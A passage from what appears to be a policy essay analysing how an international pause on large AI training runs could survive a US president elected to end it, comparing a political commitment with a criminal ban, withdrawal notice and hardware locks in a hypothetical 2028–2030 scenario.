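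**An end date.** Finke also proposes a first term of five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions that must be met before governments can safely relax the cap, including protection against AI that escapes control and against catastrophic misuse. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end. This follows Koremenos's logic, since nobody knows what AI will look like in 2032.

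However, a presidential term lasts four years, so each five-year period of the agreement would end in a later presidential term than the one in which it began. A president who disliked the pause could let it expire without withdrawing, so a law against withdrawal would not apply. Companies would know the expiry date in advance and, as Finke warns, could spend the last year preparing for it. Congress could reduce this risk by giving the domestic cap a later end date than the agreement, or by making renewal automatic unless both houses voted against it.

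### A president elected to end the pause

Suppose the United States and China begin a pause in the summer of 2027. In November 2028, a candidate who promised to end it wins the presidency, and the candidate's party ends up with 54 Senate seats.

In the first version, the pause rests on a political commitment and presidential orders. In the second, Congress has made it a crime to exceed the cap and has required a vote before any withdrawal. The agreement requires twelve months' notice and allows inspectors in both countries, and large clusters cannot exceed the cap without a key from each government.

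| Date | Without the devices | With them |
|---|---|---|
| November 2028 | Companies reserve chips and prepare large runs. China does the same. | Companies make plans, but lenders wait to see whether Congress will repeal the ban. |
| January 2029 | The new president cancels the orders on the first day. | The president gives notice without a vote. The criminal ban and the hardware locks remain. |
| February | American runs are under way and China resumes its own. | Opponents sue over the notice. Allies of the president introduce a repeal bill. |
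| May | A company finishes a run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the draft halt agreement's cap. | The repeal bill gets 54 votes in the Senate, six short of ending debate. |
| Autumn | Several companies sell models that the pause would have prevented. | A trial court rules and the losing side appeals. |
| January 2030 | Neither country has anything left to withdraw from. | The notice expires. China treats the agreement as over, but American companies still face the ban. |

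The May date in the first version is based on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would need about four months for such a run, according to Scher and colleagues' figures. A larger cluster would finish sooner.

In the second version, the president would not have to wait a year, because the attorney general could announce in February that prosecutors would ignore the ban. Companies might still hesitate. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so the next administration could charge them until early 2034 for a training run in early 2029. The president could remove much of that risk by pardoning executives before leaving office, though a pardon might not cover civil penalties if Congress had let state attorneys general seek them.

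The locks would cause a separate delay. A company that wanted to avoid them would need unlocked chips and somewhere to run them. A new site would take four to twelve months to build, by the construction times Finke cites. American inspectors would still be in China during that time, unless Beijing decided the United States had already broken the agreement and sent them home.

By January 2030 the devices would begin to work against each other. The criminal ban would still restrain American companies, but China would no longer have a duty to stop. By leaving, the American president would have created the one-sided limit that Dodge and Hochberg warn about. Senators who supported the ban in May would find it harder to defend after the first large Chinese training run, and six of them changing their votes could be enough to end it.

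The devices would probably extend the pause by a year or somewhat more. In that time, the president might settle for renegotiating the cap, as presidents have sometimes done with agreements they campaigned against, or an accident might change the politics. Neither would be likely in the first version, where the pause ends before the new cabinet is in place.

The outcome depends heavily on the Senate. If the president's party held 60 seats, or if 51 senators were willing to abolish the filibuster, Congress could repeal the ban and approve the withdrawal within weeks. Only the notice period and the locks would then keep the pause in place. Voters who had just elected a president and a Congress to end the pause could reasonably ask why a Chinese official still held one of the keys to those locks.
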